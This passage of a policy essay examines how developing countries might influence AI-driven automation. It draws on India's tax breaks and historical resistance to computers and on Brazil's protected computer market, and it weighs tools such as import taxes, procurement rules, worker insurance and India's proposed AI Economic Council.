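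The old cheap loan changed how a factory made its shirts, but this tax break mainly affects where companies build data centers, which need very large amounts of capital and few workers once they are running. It has little effect on how an Indian bank uses labor, because a bank that wants to replace clerks can rent AI from a data center in India or Singapore at much the same price.

The exemption may also cost India a lot of revenue. Suppose a data center earns a foreign company $100 million a year in profit that India would otherwise tax at 25 percent. India gives up $25 million a year, or $525 million over 21 years, if the company would have come anyway. If it would otherwise have built in another country, India gives up no revenue and gains the construction work.

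Two recent models suggest that tax breaks seldom determine where data centers are built. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that investors care most about how long it takes to get electricity, with energy prices and tax incentives secondary. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries and estimated that the cost of producing AI computing differs between them by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware is the largest cost and sells at a world price. Lokshin concluded that buyers care more about stable regulation, enforceable data rules and credible power contracts than about these cost differences.

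The Indian government says the exemption is meant to provide "investment certainty," which fits Lokshin's finding. But a company can plan around a fixed 10 percent rate as easily as around zero, so India might have provided the same certainty while giving up less revenue. Other governments are making similar offers, such as Uzbekistan's tax exemptions and discounted electricity for AI and data center investors. When neighboring countries match each other's offers, the investors keep the benefit and none of the countries gains an advantage.

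David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development warns about the cost of such offers. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly (Grigorian 2026, *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*). Tax exemptions are especially easy to overlook because a budget records grants as spending but may not record revenue the state never collects. Grigorian would rather see governments improve their own administration and make it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

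Subsidized computing costs the government much less. Indian projects had received 9.3 million chip-hours by August 2026, at ₹65 an hour. If the market price were ₹110 an hour, the subsidy would come to about ₹420 million, or $4.5 million. But the low price doesn't depend on what the resulting model does, so a team building a portable cancer test could pay the same rate as one building a voice system to replace call center agents. A government that wants labor-using techniques could reserve the discount for projects that help people do more.

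Donated credits can mislead a buyer just as a cheap loan can. Suppose a welfare office employs 12 clerks at $1,500 a year each, or $18,000 in all. An AI company offers a service that normally costs $24,000 a year and gives the office the first year free. The office saves $18,000 in that year and then pays $6,000 a year more than the clerks cost, so by the fifth year it has lost money overall. By then it may also be hard to find clerks who know the work. An office can avoid this loss at no cost by comparing bids at the full price.

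### India's resistance to computers

From the 1960s, India tried to slow the spread of computers to protect jobs and save foreign currency. The best-known conflict was at the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation. According to Scroll.in, violent protests broke out when its Mumbai office installed a computer in 1963. The insurance employees' union planned a one-day strike against computers for November 25, 1966, according to the record of the Lok Sabha (1966), India's lower house of parliament.

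Bassett's *Foreign Computers in 1960s India* describes unions that used evidence from the United States and Europe to argue that computers would destroy jobs. They called for laws against computers and blocked some installations. The Indian government, short of foreign exchange, imposed heavy import duties and made buyers guarantee that a computer would earn foreign currency.

In 1969 the government appointed a committee led by the economist V. M. Dandekar. Its members included the industrialist Naval Tata and the trade unionist G. Ramanujam. The committee published its findings in *Report of the Committee on Automation* (Dandekar, Ramanujam and colleagues, 1972). Scroll.in reports that the committee expected no major effect on jobs, at a time when few organizations had computers and most of those used them for calculation. The finding was therefore weak evidence about what would happen if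 computers spread.

A book about the Tata group, summarized in Deccan Herald, claims that India's finance minister, Charan Singh, rejected a proposal from Tata Consultancy Services in the late 1970s to computerize tax administration, and that the government feared mass unemployment. The book tells the story from the company's side. Still, such a decision could cost a government revenue. If better records raised tax collection by 1 percent in a country that collects $10 billion a year, the extra $100 million would pay more than 66,000 clerks $1,500 each.

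Banks also moved slowly. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry* (1984) covered branch work and check clearing. Five years later, the Reserve Bank's next committee used the word "computerisation" and devoted chapters to cash machines and training. In the meantime, even a bank barred from installing a computer could send its data to a service bureau, which processed data for other organizations. Service bureaus were already popular in the 1960s, according to Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights*.

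India's government began to ease computer imports in 1984 and opened the economy much further in 1991. Software exports then grew into an industry with, according to Bassett, $100 billion in yearly revenue and nearly 3 million employees. Bassett traces its origins to the 1960s, when the rules were strict. The requirement to earn foreign currency may have helped, because it gave companies that needed a computer a reason to sell programming abroad, as Tata Consultancy Services did in the 1970s.

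The export condition resembles Levy Yeyati's distinction between exporters and local service firms, and it supports that distinction better than it supports holding back computers in general. The restrictions on insurance offices and tax departments did not train many programmers, and they delayed better service for customers and taxpayers. Nobody has measured how many clerks kept their jobs because of the restrictions, so the benefit is unknown.

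By 2002 the Communist Party of India (Marxist) had narrowed its position, accepting new technology in new enterprises but wanting protection for workers where it eliminated jobs in existing ones (quoted in *Thinking Together*, People's Democracy, 2003). A company could get around such a rule by opening a subsidiary with the new system and letting the old office shrink as people retired.

India could enforce its import rules on computers in the 1960s because they were large machines that had to pass through customs. An AI service runs over the same internet connection as email, so a government today would have far more trouble even finding out who uses it.

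### Brazil's reserved market

In 1977 Brazil's military government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian-owned companies, while IBM and other foreign firms could still make large computers. A 1984 law set the policy to end in October 1992. The researcher Steven Beck interviewed officials and companies in 1987. Edison Dytz, an army colonel who ran the agency in charge of the policy, told him that local companies would not develop their own products while copying foreign ones was easier.

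The copying continued inside the protected market, where every Brazilian personal computer was a clone of a well-known design. Prices were also high, according to the 1987 averages in Beck (2012), *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990*.

| Computer with printer | Legal price in Brazil | Price in the United States | Smuggler's price in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model (PC-XT type) | $5,850 | $1,850 | $2,460 |
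| Faster model (PC-AT type) | $9,160 | $2,900 | $3,860 |

*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) compares machines of similar quality, using 2,461 advertised prices for 513 models between 1984 and 1992 and adjusting for memory, disk size and other features. It puts Brazilian prices 70 to 100 percent above international ones. Its yearly ratios suggest a smaller gap of about 20 to 30 percent in 1987 and 1988, when official exchange rates distorted the comparison. The smugglers' prices are a useful check because they don't depend on an official rate. In 1987, a legal buyer paid more than twice as much as a smuggler's customer.

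Luzio and Greenstein also found that Brazilian computers were three to five years behind the best price and performance available abroad. Brazilian prices fell by about 17 percent a year before 1990. At that rate, a three-year lag would make the same machine about 75 percent more expensive, which fits their main estimate. The price gap would be much larger for a protected AI supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If that continues, a supplier one year behind would charge 13 times the world price.

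Brazil's restrictions on computer imports mostly hurt buyers who could not use smuggled machines. Large companies and public agencies were too easy to raid, so they bought Brazilian computers, while individuals and small businesses bought smuggled ones and went without official repairs. Smuggled machines made up about a quarter of Brazil's microcomputers in 1987 and, by one estimate, 65 percent of the market by 1991. When the government tried to extend the policy to car electronics, car makers argued that it would damage their exports, and the government gave way.

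Luzio and Greenstein (1995) estimated that protection cost buyers nearly 20 percent of what the country spent on Brazilian microcomputers. Applying that share to the sales figures in the study's earlier 1993 version gives a total of roughly $430 million for 1984 to 1988.

The policy did create skilled jobs.

| Employees in Brazil's computer industry | 1981 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian companies | 8,800 | 34,586 |
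| Foreign companies | 12,200 | 7,425 |

In 1986, Brazilian companies employed 189 graduates in product development for each $100 million of sales, compared with 19 at foreign companies. The buyers' loss was about $2,500 a year for each of the 34,586 jobs at Brazilian companies. Each additional job cost more than that, because some of these jobs would have existed without the policy and the estimate leaves out the higher prices of other protected equipment.

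Skilled people were not enough to make the companies competitive. Brazilian firms spent about 10 percent of their sales on research and development, a share similar to that in rich countries, but 310 firms together spent only $154 million in 1986. IBM alone spent more than thirty times as much. Cobra, the state-owned computer company, had 50 engineers work for six years on an operating system called SOX, which cost $20 million. SOX won international certification in 1989, but Cobra abandoned it soon afterward because it did not sell.

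Itautec did better by making equipment for banks. It belonged to a banking group, so its engineers had a large customer close by with problems to solve. From 2001 it exported cash machines to the United States and Europe.

Foreign governments also influenced Brazil's policy. In November 1987 the United States announced plans for 100 percent tariffs on Brazilian products such as shoes and orange juice, in a dispute over software and access to Brazil's computer market. The tariffs would have hurt shoe workers in response to a policy that protected computer makers. The United States suspended the plan in February 1988 after Brazil made some concessions.

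Fernando Collor promised to end the policy and became president in 1990. Computer prices then fell by about 15 percent a quarter, compared with less than 5 percent before. Between 1989 and 1992, the industry's sales fell by 32 percent, employment by 30 percent and spending on research and development by 67 percent. A severe recession and very high inflation account for part of these declines. Many Brazilian companies formed joint ventures with IBM and other former rivals, and most soon held only a minority share.

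Some of the benefit of protecting Brazil's computer industry lasted. In 1997 six Brazilian companies still sold about a quarter of branded personal computers in the country. Beck judged the legacy mixed, with real gains in skills and banking equipment but not in chips or large computers, and the evidence supports that view. Fifteen years of protection can train thousands of engineers, but a country can also pay to train them directly, without making every hospital and factory buy worse computers.

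### Tools governments could use now

Governments have several less drastic ways to influence how firms use AI, but each needs staff to run it and leaves firms some room to avoid it.

| Tool | Who would run it | Position it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on imported AI services | Tax office, with help from banks that handle foreign payments | Limiting dependence |
| Public purchasing that favors augmentation | Ministries and purchasing agencies | Techniques that use labor |
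| Fund for adapting AI to local needs | Science ministry or public research body | Techniques that use labor |
| Insurance for displaced workers | Social security agency | The most productive technique |
| AI Economic Council | New central body working with existing regulators | Delaying automation |

A tax on imported AI would raise money but protect few jobs. In the example of the clerk whose answers cost 20 cents each, the AI's price had fallen to 3.1 cents an answer, so the tax would have to be about 550 percent to make the clerk cheaper. If the firm also spent 10 cents a query on checking and installation, the tax would still need to be about 225 percent. A 20 percent tax would change a firm's decision only where the two costs were already close.

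The tax would be cheap to run if a few large suppliers registered and paid it, as many already do with sales taxes on digital services. Firms could avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary buy the service, or by buying accounting software with built-in AI. They could also run an open-weight model, which would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but wouldn't save any clerks' jobs. The larger risk is retaliation of the kind Brazil faced. India dropped its special taxes on foreign digital companies in 2024 and 2025, while trying to avoid a trade dispute with the United States.

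Public purchasing gives governments more influence because they are already spending the money. *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026) puts public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries at 13 percent of their output, or about $5.4 trillion a year. If 1 percent of that went to AI, it would be $54 billion. But at the same rates, a country with an output of $20 billion would spend only $26 million on AI, too little to make a large developer redesign a product. Several countries buying together could ask for more.

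A rule that accepted a 10 percent higher price for tools that assist staff would add at most $100,000 to a $1 million contract. Suppliers could get around it by calling any product an assistant, and a ministry could buy an assistant and cut staff the next year. Paying by result would be harder to cheat. A health ministry might pay a supplier for each patient whom a nurse treats with the tool's help, so that the supplier earns nothing from a nurse who has lost her job. Governments should also avoid combining the price rule with a preference for domestic brands, since such a preference was expensive for public agencies in Brazil.

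An adaptation fund would pay for work that foreign developers neglect, such as fitting a model to a local language or to national medical guidelines. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that each adapted model would cost less than $10 million, which makes a fund one of the cheaper tools, although the work must be repeated as better models appear. A fund can easily pay for things nobody uses, as happened with SOX, or for work that a company would have done anyway. Brazil's 1991 law required computer companies to spend 5 percent of their revenue on research and development, which gave them a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as research. A fund could reduce both problems by withholding half of each grant until a hospital or a bank had used the product for a year.

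Insurance lets firms automate and compensates the workers they displace. Suppose that 1 million formal workers earn $1,500 a year and AI displaces 20,000 of them each year. Paying each displaced worker half the old wage for a year would cost $15 million, which a contribution of 1 percent of wages would cover. If firms displaced 100,000 people in one year, claims would reach $75 million. If other employers hired 20,000 people a year, 80,000 would still be looking for work when the payments ended. Insurance is therefore affordable when automation is gradual, which is one reason it cannot replace every measure to slow automation.

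Firms could avoid the contributions by hiring people off the books, and a Philippine company could put agents on "floating status" instead of dismissing them. Some workers would claim benefits while doing informal work. The scheme would also exclude most workers in poor countries, who have no employer to pay contributions for them, including street vendors who lost customers to laid-off clerks.

In January 2026, India's Economic Survey proposed an AI Economic Council that would sort AI uses by readiness. Before a major deployment, the council would require an assessment of the effect on workers and a plan to help those who lose their jobs. Firms would also register AI products and publish reports so that officials could see how fast AI was spreading. The council would be separate from the AI Governance Group that the electronics ministry has proposed, and existing regulators would enforce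 most rules in their own industries.

A staff of 200 earning $20,000 each would cost $4 million a year, but the delays could do more harm than that expense. In the region with one radiologist, a six-month review of the AI tool would leave 90,000 chest X-rays unread. The council could limit this harm by exempting tools that do work nobody is doing now.

The Survey relies mainly on rewards to get firms to cooperate. A company that met its obligations could get faster approvals, fewer audits, access to government data and public contracts. Those rewards mean little to a private call center or a chain of shops that doesn't want government work. A company could also underestimate job losses in its assessment, split a project into parts too small to need one, or cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. Regulators could catch some of this by comparing each firm's forecast with its payroll a year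 later.

The obligations described in most detail are heavier for companies that handle more Indian data, earn more revenue from that data, or train general-purpose models. They do not depend on how many jobs are at stake. A bank that replaced 5,000 clerks with a rented foreign model might face lighter obligations than a 50-person developer that trained a model on the data of millions of people.

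The Survey calls setting the pace of adoption one of the council's most urgent duties, but its timetable puts coordination first, then new capacity, and binding rules last. Although this order makes sense if the main danger is a bad law written too early, it does not suit a government that wants to slow automation, because firms can adopt AI much faster than a ministry can complete three phases. In Kenya and Nigeria, most of the firms that had ever used AI by 2025 had started within the previous three years. A council that wanted to affect the pace would need at least one binding rule at the start, perhaps one requiring large employers to report planned cuts in office staff.
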